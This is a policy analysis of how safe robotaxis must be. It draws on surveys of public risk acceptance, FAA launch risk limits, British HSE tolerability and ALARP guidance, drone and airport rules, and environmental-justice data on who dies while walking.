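In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) directly asked 499 people in China what risks they would accept from human-driven or self-driving traffic. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each person to questions about one of the two types of traffic. One question described a risk of one road-crash death per 10,000 people each year. Respondents chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

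More people accept a risk when it is rarer. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship for each group and compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. Half of the Korean respondents, for example, accepted 10 deaths per million people a year from human driving but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The averages across different levels of acceptance were:

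| Harm | Times safer, South Korea | Times safer, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. That multiple, which respondents were never asked to name, compares the risk they would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers. But real traffic killed about 85 Koreans per million a year, more than eight times the risk that half of the respondents would accept from human drivers. A self-driving car would have to be 38 times as safe as real traffic to satisfy half of the respondents. A regulator using these answers would therefore have to choose between a factor of 4.5 and a factor of 38.

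The lower standard is at least achievable. For injuries, it requires a rate ratio of at most 0.25 based on the Korean answers, or 0.42 based on the Chinese ones. Waymo's ratios for pedestrians and cyclists meet both limits when compared against its own benchmark. Against the lower IIHS rates, the pedestrian ratio meets only the Chinese limit and the cyclist ratio meets neither. The respondents lived in countries where Waymo does not drive, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were not representative.

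The survey did not specify whether the person who died was a passenger or a pedestrian. In three further experiments, respondents imagined taking a taxi. Korean students rated their willingness to ride at 6.1 out of 10 for an average human driver and 4.6 for an equally safe self-driving taxi. When another 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That suggests five times as safe is enough for riders, but no group read about a taxi that was only twice as safe, so a smaller improvement might also have been enough.

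In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also asked about riding, surveying 4,566 Americans across three studies. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel stated what share of the average driver's accidents a driverless Uber or Lyft would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that avoided 10% of those accidents. People who considered themselves better drivers demanded a larger reduction, and most rated their own driving very highly. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

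Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had misread this scale as a ranking among drivers, so they used a ranking in the second study and got similar results. In the third, they told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but not of driverless cars. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that this overconfidence is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

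None of these studies asked anyone to answer as a pedestrian, and pedestrians might well answer differently. A driver considering a driverless taxi compares it with her own driving, so her opinion of her own skill matters. A pedestrian compares it with whoever would otherwise be driving past, so she may accept a smaller improvement. But she might also be stricter, because she has to deal with the cars as soon as the service starts, while a rider can wait until she trusts them. Researchers could find out by giving two random groups the same crash figures and asking one to imagine riding in the car and the other to imagine crossing in front of it.

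### Passengers against pedestrians

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of a total of 1,928 Americans, including questions about pedestrians in extreme cases. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for an autonomous car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23%.

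On a 100-point scale, respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 50 if it always protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save a larger number of pedestrians. Most respondents also opposed a law requiring such sacrifices, and the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

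This result gives bystanders less support than people often suppose. A car is far more likely to endanger one pedestrian than ten, and with one life on each side, most respondents would not sacrifice the passenger. Kauppinen, by contrast, would direct the danger towards the passenger by default, because the passenger chose to travel by car. Bonnefon and colleagues also note that the surveys left out uncertainty about the outcome, so the deaths they described were certain. When a car's planning software decides how much room to leave a cyclist, it divides small risks between road users, and none of the paths it could take makes a death certain.

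Later experiments replaced certain deaths with risks. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Björn Meder and colleagues described a car that could stay in its lane or swerve, and that risked hitting a different person in each case. Participants tended to regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), let a representative sample of Germans choose a car's manoeuvres in everyday traffic. The participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to make other road users safer. The conflict between passengers and bystanders may therefore be milder over small risks than over certain deaths, though the participants did not have to bear the risks they accepted.

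### What people on foot and on bicycles think

Most polls ask about riding in driverless cars. The American Automobile Association (AAA) interviewed more than 1,000 American drivers in January 2025 and found that 61% were nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that 13% would trust one, up from 9%.

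YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary in 2026, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that the discomfort was about riding in one, so people who would refuse a ride might not mind walking past the same car. Jervis also reports that job losses were the greatest fear. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable too, but that they tend to expect the cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day.

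The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo already operates, between February and May 2026. Most doubted that driverless taxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). So nearly all of these residents encounter the taxis only as bystanders, if at all.

Research on how encounters with driverless cars affect pedestrians' opinions is "exceedingly scarce", according to *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a study in which people crossed in front of such cars in virtual reality. The best-known surveys of people who share real streets with driverless cars come from Pittsburgh, where Uber began testing in 2016 with employees at the wheel. The local cycling group Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH) ran two of them.

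BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) covers responses from 321 members and 798 other people. Its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) covers 795 respondents, of whom 53% had shared the road with a self-driving car while cycling and 61% had encountered one on foot. In both surveys, respondents felt safer around self-driving cars than around human drivers. By contrast, only 10% of American drivers in a 2017 AAA survey said they would feel safer sharing the road with driverless vehicles, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*.

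BikePGH suggests that its respondents' view reflects their frustration with human drivers. Many praised self-driving cars for keeping to the speed limit and not harassing cyclists. Others described close calls, and one cyclist reported that a car's mirror had hit him. On Railroad Street, cyclists have to turn to cross the tracks at a right angle, and several felt that the self-driving cars did not give them room to turn. Some pedestrians were uneasy because they could not tell whether a car had seen them.

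After Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, 37% of the 2019 respondents thought worse of sharing the road with self-driving cars, while about 60% had not changed their minds. Many of those who commented blamed Uber more than the technology. Because people chose whether to answer, changes between the two surveys may partly reflect who replied. The test cars also carried employees who could take over, so neither survey measured how people feel about a car with nobody at the wheel.

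### From majority approval to consent

About 70% of the 2019 respondents approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground, and 19% disapproved. Many of the people at risk are missing from this result, so it does not amount to the public's consent. Nearly half of the respondents said they were BikePGH members, 94% had a car in the household, and fewer than 5% were under 24. AAA's polls of drivers leave out children and blind people, who also have to cross the street.

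A larger random sample would include more kinds of people, but small groups would still hardly affect the overall approval rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents use wheelchairs. If all ten object, overall approval can still be 99%. If seven of the ten approve, the share of all wheelchair users who approve could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

People may also approve of testing without accepting its terms. BikePGH's respondents split evenly between "yes", "no" and "not sure" on whether to limit self-driving cars to 25 mph and whether to require two employees in each car. They overwhelmingly wanted companies to report incidents to the authorities.

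Even a perfect poll would find some people who object. In the Pittsburgh survey, about 150 people (19%) did. Their neighbours' approval does not count as their consent, because only the person at risk can give that consent.

Defenders of majority decisions can reply that nobody gets individual consent for ordinary traffic either. Elected governments set speed limits, alcohol limits and licensing rules, which determine how much danger drivers may impose on pedestrians. Researchers cannot easily decide for governments how much danger is acceptable. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk, and Liu and colleagues call the acceptable level a political matter. A hearing of the 96th U.S. Congress (1979–1980) was about how legislators should make such trade-offs.

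This is a good argument for letting voters or their representatives decide, but it replaces consent with political authority. It also applies only where they have made a decision, and Uber did not need permission to test in Tempe. An opinion poll cannot substitute for such a decision, because respondents do not have to hear the other side and cannot use a poll to vote anyone out of office.

A real vote might protect bystanders fairly well. If only 5% of residents use the taxis, bystanders would be the large majority. But wheelchair users could still be outvoted, and children could not vote. A legislature could give both groups some protection by limiting the risk to any one person, whatever the majority prefers.

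## How other industries limit risk to the uninvolved public

Some regulators cap the risk to any one person. The American rules for rocket launches and the British guidelines for hazardous industry both set a stricter limit for the public than for workers. Drone and airport rules protect uninvolved people in other ways. The risk limits could be a starting point for robotaxis, but some apply to a single flight and others to a whole year.

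### Rocket launches

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket in the United States. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all of these licences now come under one set of rules, called Part 450.

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets limits on the risk each launch may pose to the public. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries must not exceed 0.0001, which is an average of one for every 10,000 launches at that limit. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed or seriously injured.

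The rules need both limits because a launch can meet one and exceed the other. If debris threatens only a family of four on a remote farm, and each of them faces a risk of 1 in 100,000, the collective risk is 0.00004. That meets the collective limit, but each person's risk is ten times the individual limit. If the rocket instead flies over a city of a million people who each face a risk of 1 in a billion, each person's risk is well below the individual limit, but the collective risk is ten times the collective limit.

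The limits for people who do other essential work at the launch site or a neighbouring one allow twice as much collective risk as the limits for the public, and ten times as much individual risk. They have no part in the launch, but they know about it and earn their living at the site.

Operators must also guard against failures that could hurt many people at once. One way is to show that if a failure happens, it will cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties, however unlikely the failure is. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) objects that even a very reliable vehicle returning from orbit can fail this test because it has to pass over populated land. A similar test for a driverless car would measure how badly it would hurt someone its software had missed, which in practice would limit its speed wherever people walk.

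The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) loosened the collective limit, replacing 0.00003 expected casualties for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) with 0.0001 for all three together. The US Air Force had already made a similar change after more than 5,000 launches. The FAA also rounds the calculated risk to one significant figure, so a launch with 0.000149 expected casualties meets the limit.

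One company, Orbital Sciences, wanted a looser individual limit as well, and cited the industry's safety record. The FAA refused, saying that an absence of casualties was to be expected after only a few thousand American launches. The rule of three used for track tests supports the refusal, since 5,000 launches without a casualty are consistent with a risk of up to 0.0006 per launch, six times the current collective limit.

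### Many launches, no yearly limit

Someone who faced the maximum individual risk from each of 100 launches in a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. Most people near a launch site face much less than the maximum, but Part 450 doesn't limit a person's total risk over a year.

Until June 2026, the FAA capped the number of aircraft that could cross the outer parts of areas where space debris might fall. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the cap was 6,412 aircraft a year, which made the FAA 95% confident that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. These figures imply a risk of about 1 in 10 million for each crossing. The FAA has removed the cap, though aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous parts. If 20,000 aircraft a year crossed at the same risk, the chance of a fatal accident in 80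 years would rise from 5% to about 15%, even though each flight would be as safe as before. The total risk from a robotaxi fleet could rise in the same way if the fleet grows without becoming safer per mile.

The FAA has considered a yearly risk "budget" for the whole launch industry. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, whose members came from industry and government, discussed the idea but did not agree on an approach. It did ask the FAA to consider higher risk limits, arguing in part that strict limits over land push launches onto the same stretches of ocean and raise the risk to ships there. That transfer of risk is real, but it is a weak reason to expose more people on land unless the risk at sea falls by more.

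So far the FAA has kept the collective and individual limits. In October 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised simpler licensing with the same safety standards (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*). According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the FAA published three proposals on 9 November that would change how operators guard against failures that cause multiple casualties. Under one proposal, a spacecraft that falls out of orbit naturally could qualify by breaking into small enough pieces. According to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026), comments are open until 9 December and a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

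### Tolerable risk in British industry

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, including the danger workplaces pose to people outside them. In 1986 the head of a public inquiry into a new nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). In HSE's terms, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit and trusting that somebody is controlling it, whereas accepting a risk means being content to leave it as it is. HSE also wrote that the final judgement belongs partly to the people who bear the risk, and that people want imposed risks to be far smaller than those they choose.

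HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies this idea to industry in general. It gives three yearly risks of death as guidelines:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that a worker should normally face.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that a member of the public should face from a risk imposed "in the wider interest of society".
- 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses an upper and a lower limit on risk. It normally rules out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever the benefits. If the risk is between the limits, the company must reduce it to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

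The upper limits "rarely bite", in HSE's words, because most industries do much better and public concern usually forces action first. HSE can also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still acted because some landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk.

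HSE and the FAA both allow workers ten times the individual risk that they allow the public, a much smaller ratio than the factor of 1,000 that Starr proposed for voluntary and involuntary risks. Neither regulator derived the factor of ten from a measurement of what the public wants, so there is no special reason to use it for roads.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 also looks lenient today. When HSE first published it, traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, or about 1 in 11,000, so the limit for one industrial hazard was close to the risk from all road traffic. By 2025 the risk of dying on the roads had fallen to about 1 in 44,000.

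### What ALARP would require of a robotaxi company

The legal test behind ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The company can't cite a lack of money or choose a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

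HSE does not define "gross" disproportion, but its guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives inspectors of hazardous sites some figures. Close to the broadly acceptable level of risk, a safety measure may have to cost more than one or two times its benefit before a company can refuse it. At the upper limit, the factor is at least ten. The guidance values each death prevented at about £1 million, a figure from 2001.

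Suppose a company with 2,000 robotaxis could add a low-mounted sensor to each one for £500 a year, and that this would prevent one pedestrian death every five years. The sensors would cost £5 million for each death prevented, or five times the benefit. The company would have to install them if pedestrians faced a risk near the upper limit, but could probably refuse if the risk were close to the broadly acceptable level.

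HSE also wants companies to check whether a measure that would cost too much to apply everywhere is worthwhile in particular places. A robotaxi company might not have to limit its cars to 11 mph past every parked car, but it might have to do so outside schools at the start and end of the school day.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest a dangerous site, rather than to an average resident. The equivalent for robotaxis might be a child who walks to school along the busiest robotaxi route, or a wheelchair user who crosses the depot entrance every day. Inspectors of hazardous sites can also give extra weight to nearby schools and hospitals and to the number of children and older people at risk.

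### Measures that move risk to other people

A safety measure may protect one group by endangering another. If both risks come from the same hazard, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) subtracts the added risk from the benefit. For example, a fan that blows fumes out of a factory protects the workers, but the harm to people outside counts against it. If the measure creates a different hazard, the company must reduce both risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Platforms on scaffolding shield passers-by from falling objects, but the scaffolders who put them up might fall. HSE would not allow the platforms if, with both risks properly controlled, the risk to the scaffolders were greater than the risk the platforms prevent.

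A factory can make itself safer by storing less of a dangerous chemical and having tankers deliver it more often, but this moves some of the risk to people along the route. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gave this example in a circular it has since withdrawn, and expected the company to count that risk to the extent that it had control over it. A robotaxi company controls its software and routes, so by this standard it would have to count the risk to people on the streets it uses.

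Counting the risk does not guarantee that bystanders are better protected. In the town of 100,000 people described earlier, the cautious version of the software prevents five injuries to cyclists but causes eight to other people. HSE's rules would not favour it, whether the collisions count as one hazard or as different hazards, because it adds more risk than it removes.

The individual limit might not help the cyclists either. With the ordinary software, each has a yearly injury risk of 645 in 100,000. If 1 injury in 100 is fatal, the yearly risk of death is about 6 in 100,000, which is below HSE's limit of 10 in 100,000. The company would still have to look for other ways to protect cyclists, such as avoiding roads where many of them ride.

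### Drones and people who have not agreed to take part

American and European drone rules both have a category for people who have no part in the flight, but they define it differently. Under the FAA's Part 107, which covers small drones, the category includes everyone not directly participating in the drone's operation. The pilot may not fly over these people unless they are under a protective structure or inside a stationary vehicle, or the drone meets extra safety requirements.

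European drone rules also count people as uninvolved if they don't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. According to guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, people are involved only if they can choose whether to take part, broadly understand the risk, have reasonable protection and can stay at the event if they refuse. A loudspeaker announcement or a line on a concert ticket is not enough, because the operator has to ask each person. By this standard, a sign saying that driverless cars use a street would not make the pedestrians there count as involved.

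American rules limit how badly a drone flown over people may injure someone. The lightest drones, up to 250 grams, may fly over people if they have no exposed rotors that could cut skin. Some heavier drones may fly over people if they would injure a person no more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. A third category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but has tighter restrictions on where the drone can fly. A fourth category is for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

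No ordinary car could meet an energy limit like these. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second has 75,000 joules of kinetic energy, and even the part a pedestrian would absorb is far over the limit. A 30 kg delivery robot moving at walking pace has only about 29 joules. An energy limit could therefore work for pavement robots, though it would not cover a robot that blocks a kerb ramp.

European drone rules protect bystanders partly through distance. In the category for low-risk flights, many drones of up to 4 kg must normally stay at least 30 metres from uninvolved people, and heavier ones must stay at least 150 metres from residential areas. No drone in this category may fly over crowds, which the rules define as gatherings too dense for people to move away.

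For riskier flights, European regulators use a method called SORA, which aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The calculation behind such a target is:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people struck per crash × chance that a person struck dies

Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a district with 1,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, each crash would kill 0.01 people on average. To stay within a limit of one death per million hours, the drone could crash no more than once in 10,000 hours. Over a district ten times as crowded, it could crash no more than once in 100,000 hours.

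Under the FAA's Part 107 rules, someone must keep the drone in sight unless the agency grants a waiver, which makes long delivery routes hard to run. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. It sets five categories by how many people live or work beneath the route, with stricter conditions for more crowded areas, and would not allow flights over open-air crowds. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks, but only on how aircraft signal their position and which must give way, questions that concern collisions in the air rather than people on the ground. The proposed rules had not taken effect at that point.

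### Safety zones at airports

British airports have public safety zones beyond the ends of their runways, where a crash is most likely. Planning policy discourages most new building where a resident's risk of dying in a crash would exceed about 1 in 100,000 a year. Above 1 in 10,000, the government wants no homes and expects the airport to offer to buy any that remain. Moving people away from the danger is only possible because aircraft take off and land in the same places.

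### From pedestrian deaths to a limit for robotaxis

The limits cover different harms over different periods:

| Who the limit protects | Highest risk | Harm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US launches: the whole public | 0.0001 expected casualties | Death or serious injury | Per launch |
| US launches: one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Death or serious injury | Per launch |
| US launches: all neighbouring workers | 0.0002 expected casualties | Death or serious injury | Per launch |
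| US launches: one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 | Death or serious injury | Per launch |
| British industry: one worker | 1 in 1,000 | Death | Per year |
| British industry: one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Death | Per year |
| British industry: broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | Death | Per year |
| US drones: a person struck | 15 or 34 joules | Injury of equal severity | Per impact |
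| European drones (SORA): everyone on the ground | 0.000001 expected deaths | Death | Per flight hour |
| British airports: a resident near new building | 1 in 100,000 | Death | Per year |
| British airports: a resident of an existing home | 1 in 10,000 | Death | Per year |

To compare road traffic with the yearly limits, divide the 7,080 American pedestrian deaths in 2024 by the population of about 340 million:

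7,080 / 340,000,000 ≈ 0.000021, or about 2 in 100,000 a year

This risk is a fifth of HSE's upper limit for the public and 21 times its broadly acceptable level. Someone exposed to 21 launches a year, each at the maximum individual risk, would face the same risk. The launch limit is stricter than this comparison suggests, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

The collective limit for launches is even stricter, at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. American drivers travel about 3.3 trillion miles a year and kill about 7,000 pedestrians, or 0.0001 pedestrians for every 47,000 miles. A fleet of 2,000 taxis that each drive 100 miles covers more than four times that distance in a day.

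HSE's limits apply to the people at greatest risk, but the US pedestrian death rate of 2 in 100,000 is an average. In Albuquerque the average is about 8 in 100,000. If a tenth of Americans suffer half of all pedestrian deaths, their risk is just over 10 in 100,000, slightly above HSE's upper limit. Human drivers may therefore pose a greater risk to some pedestrians than HSE would normally allow from a factory.

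A robotaxi fleet should get only part of any limit, because other traffic endangers the same people. One option is to hold the average risk from all robotaxis to HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million a year. The rate ratio they could have then depends on how much of the driving they do:

highest rate ratio = 0.000001 / (share of miles × 0.000021)

| Robotaxis' share of all miles | Highest rate ratio for pedestrian deaths |
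|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.05 |

If pedestrians' yearly risk of being killed by a robotaxi were limited to 1 in a million, robotaxis driving 1% of all miles could meet the limit while being almost five times as deadly to pedestrians as human drivers. If they drove all the miles, they would exceed it even if they cut pedestrian deaths by 90%. A yearly limit on its own is therefore too lax for a small fleet and perhaps too strict for a very large one. If the limit applied to each company separately, the total permitted risk would also grow with every new company.

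At Waymo's ratio of 0.08 for pedestrian injuries, robotaxis could drive about 60% of all miles before exceeding the limit. Against the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's ratio is 0.31, and robotaxis could drive only about 15% of all miles. Both percentages assume that deaths fall as much as injuries, which Waymo's record is too short to show.

A regulator could instead allow robotaxis half the pedestrian deaths that human drivers would cause over the same miles. If robotaxis drove 10% of the country's miles, that would be about 350 deaths a year, or roughly 1 per million people. One half is arbitrary, but a per-mile limit applies equally to small and large fleets. The regulator would still need a separate limit for the most exposed people, because the taxis may concentrate on a few streets.

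### How streets differ from launch sites and factories

A rocket launch or a new factory adds a new risk, whereas a robotaxi may replace a more dangerous human driver. An absolute risk limit that kept such a taxi off the road would lead to more deaths. The method used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) partly allows for this, because it compares safety measures with the present situation. HSE also points out that electricity kills some people each year but saves many more.

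But taxis that are safer per mile can still put pedestrians in more danger if they mostly replace walking and bus trips. Such a fleet resembles a new factory, and there is a good argument for holding it to a stricter limit.

Pedestrians are also much harder to move out of danger than people near a launch site. A launch operator can clear the public from the area where debris could fall, send the rocket over the sea or destroy it in flight. A city cannot keep pedestrians off its streets for the sake of a taxi service, and fences or bans on crossing would put the burden of protection on bystanders. The company has to restrict the taxis instead, by lowering their speed or keeping them off certain streets at certain times.

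Regulators can check a robotaxi company's risk predictions against actual injuries, an advantage they mostly lack with rocket launches. Launches are so rare that regulators must judge compliance with the risk limits almost entirely from calculations. A robotaxi fleet drives enough miles to show within a few years whether its injury rate is as low as the company predicted, although deaths and injuries to small groups take much longer to measure.

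Limits on large accidents are harder to apply to driverless cars. HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Driverless cars will rarely kill many people in one collision, but a faulty software release could cause 50 deaths in 50 different places. A rule that counts only single events would not cover these deaths, even though they share a cause. A regulator could fix this by counting all the deaths from one software fault as a single accident.

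## Environmental justice and who bears the risk

A limit on individual risk caps the danger any one person faces, but a robotaxi fleet could meet such a limit while most of its risk falls on one part of a city. Environmental justice, a political movement and field of research, deals with such uneven burdens. It grew out of disputes over where to put waste and polluting industry.

### From landfills to three questions

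In 1982 North Carolina began burying soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. Residents blocked the trucks, and police arrested more than 500 people. The landfill went ahead, but the protest led others to ask whether the choice of site was typical. A federal audit in 1983 found that three of the four large hazardous-waste landfills in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black communities. In 1987 the United Church of Christ reported that race predicted the location of commercial waste sites better than income did. Researchers have argued about the cause ever since. Companies may choose poor neighbourhoods, or neighbourhoods may become poor after a dump arrives and richer residents leave.

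One official definition of environmental justice, which the National Law Review quotes, is "the fair treatment and meaningful involvement of all people". Researchers usually divide this into three questions:

- Who bears the harm?
- Who takes part in the decision?
- Whose circumstances do the people in charge recognise?

The third question is the least obvious. A company that lets its self-driving cars wait wherever the kerb is clear may treat a kerb ramp as free space because nobody involved in the design uses a wheelchair. It could make this mistake even if it spread its cars evenly across the city and held public meetings.

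### Mapping, adding and comparing

The basic tool is a map. An analyst divides a city into small areas, estimates a burden such as traffic or air pollution in each, and compares it with census data on who lives there. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for the whole country with EJScreen, which it opened to the public in 2015. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *How Trump’s erasure of environmental data is endangering communities of color*, the tool covered 13 environmental burdens, including nearby traffic, and six demographic variables.

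EJScreen multiplied an area's ranking for a burden by an index of how many of its residents were poor or not white. Suppose one area ranks 80 out of 100 for traffic and has a demographic index of 0.5, while another ranks 60 and has an index of 0.9. The first scores 40 and the second 54, although the first has more traffic. A regulator can use the score to decide where to look first, but the score does not measure anyone's risk.

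A map of this kind also leaves out who produces the burden. *Local Inequities in the Relative Production of and Exposure to Vehicular Air* (Boeing, Lu and Pilgram, 2023) compared how much the residents of each area of Los Angeles drove with how much traffic pollution they were exposed to. Other things being equal, areas whose residents drove less had more pollution. Commuters from mostly white areas also drove through non-white areas disproportionately, compared with the reverse. The same method would work for robotaxis, comparing how many rides each area's residents take with how many injuries they suffer.

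The second tool, cumulative impact assessment, considers a new burden together with those already present. A conventional review might treat three extra injuries a year as equally serious in any district. A cumulative review would give them more weight in a district where traffic already injures 120 pedestrians than in one where it injures 40, and might require the company to first remove some other danger from the harder-hit district.

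The third is a test for disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it to. The analyst picks a practice, such as the location of a depot, and compares the rate of harm in the affected group with the rate among everyone else. If the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the organisation has to justify the practice. Even a justified practice fails the test if another would serve the purpose about as well and do less harm.

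### Current standing in American law

In 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, the first to direct federal agencies to develop strategies for environmental justice. The order did not create a right to sue. President Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 through Executive Order 14173, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* adds that the new order also required the government to close environmental justice offices as far as the law allowed.

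The EPA took EJScreen offline two weeks later. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* describes EJScreen as a leading tool for starting to examine cumulative impacts. Outside groups have rebuilt it and host copies, but these will go out of date unless somebody keeps updating the data.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and agencies wrote rules under it that also covered unintended effects, known as disparate impact. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens could not sue to enforce those rules, and in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing them a low priority. Title VI would not have covered a robotaxi company that takes no federal money in any case.

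In *As Federal Enviro Justice Policy Goes Dormant, All Is Not Lost*, the lawyers Leslie, Almonte and Henderson (2026) argue that environmental justice continues in state law and local planning. Cities and researchers can also use all three tools without federal permission if they can get the data.

### Who dies while walking

The existing burden is very uneven. The table combines death rates per person from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *QuickStats* (2023) with rates per mile from Raifman and Choma's *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity* (2022).

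| | Pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people, 2021 | Deaths per 100 million miles walked in large urban areas, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.2 | No estimate |
| Black | 4.4 | 35.2 |
| Hispanic | 3.0 | 27.9 |
| White | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Asian | 1.4 | Lower than for white people |

The gap dates back to at least 2009. The centres' earlier *QuickStats* (2020) reports rates that year of 2.5 for Black people and 1.4 for white people, a ratio of 1.8. By 2021 the ratio had risen to 2.3.

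Death rates per person can mislead if some groups walk more than others, so Raifman and Choma divided deaths by miles walked, using a national travel survey. Black Americans walked slightly less than white Americans, about 72 miles a year against 82, so the adjustment makes the disparity larger. Nationally, their death rate per mile was 2.2 times the white rate, and in the dark it was 3.4 times. The adjustment matters much more for cycling. An earlier analysis had put the Black death rate per person at 1.25 times the white rate, but per mile it was 4.5 times as high. That figure is imprecise because the survey included few Black cyclists, but even the low end of its range puts the Black rate well above the white rate.

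Raifman and Choma did not test what causes the gap. They list possible reasons, including alcohol, slower emergency care, and worse pavements and crossings. A mile beside a fast six-lane road is also more dangerous than a mile on a quiet street, and the survey does not distinguish between the two.

There is less evidence on income. A newsletter article by abio repeats a figure for Washington, DC, that lower-income neighbourhoods have eight times as many traffic deaths as the wealthiest area. The figure includes people in cars and is not adjusted for population or traffic. *Pedestrian Traffic Deaths Among Residents, Visitors, and Homeless Persons* (Hickox, Williams and colleagues, 2014) covers the county that includes Las Vegas, where about 1.4 residents per 100,000 died each year while walking. The rate among homeless people was many times higher, partly because they spend far more time near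 traffic.

The risk to pedestrians also varies with age. In *Motor Vehicle Traffic-Related Pedestrian Deaths*, which covers 2001 to 2010, people aged 75 and over had the highest death rates, although older people walk fewer miles. One reason is that the same impact is more likely to kill them. A robotaxi fleet that hit people of all ages equally often would therefore still kill disproportionately many older people.

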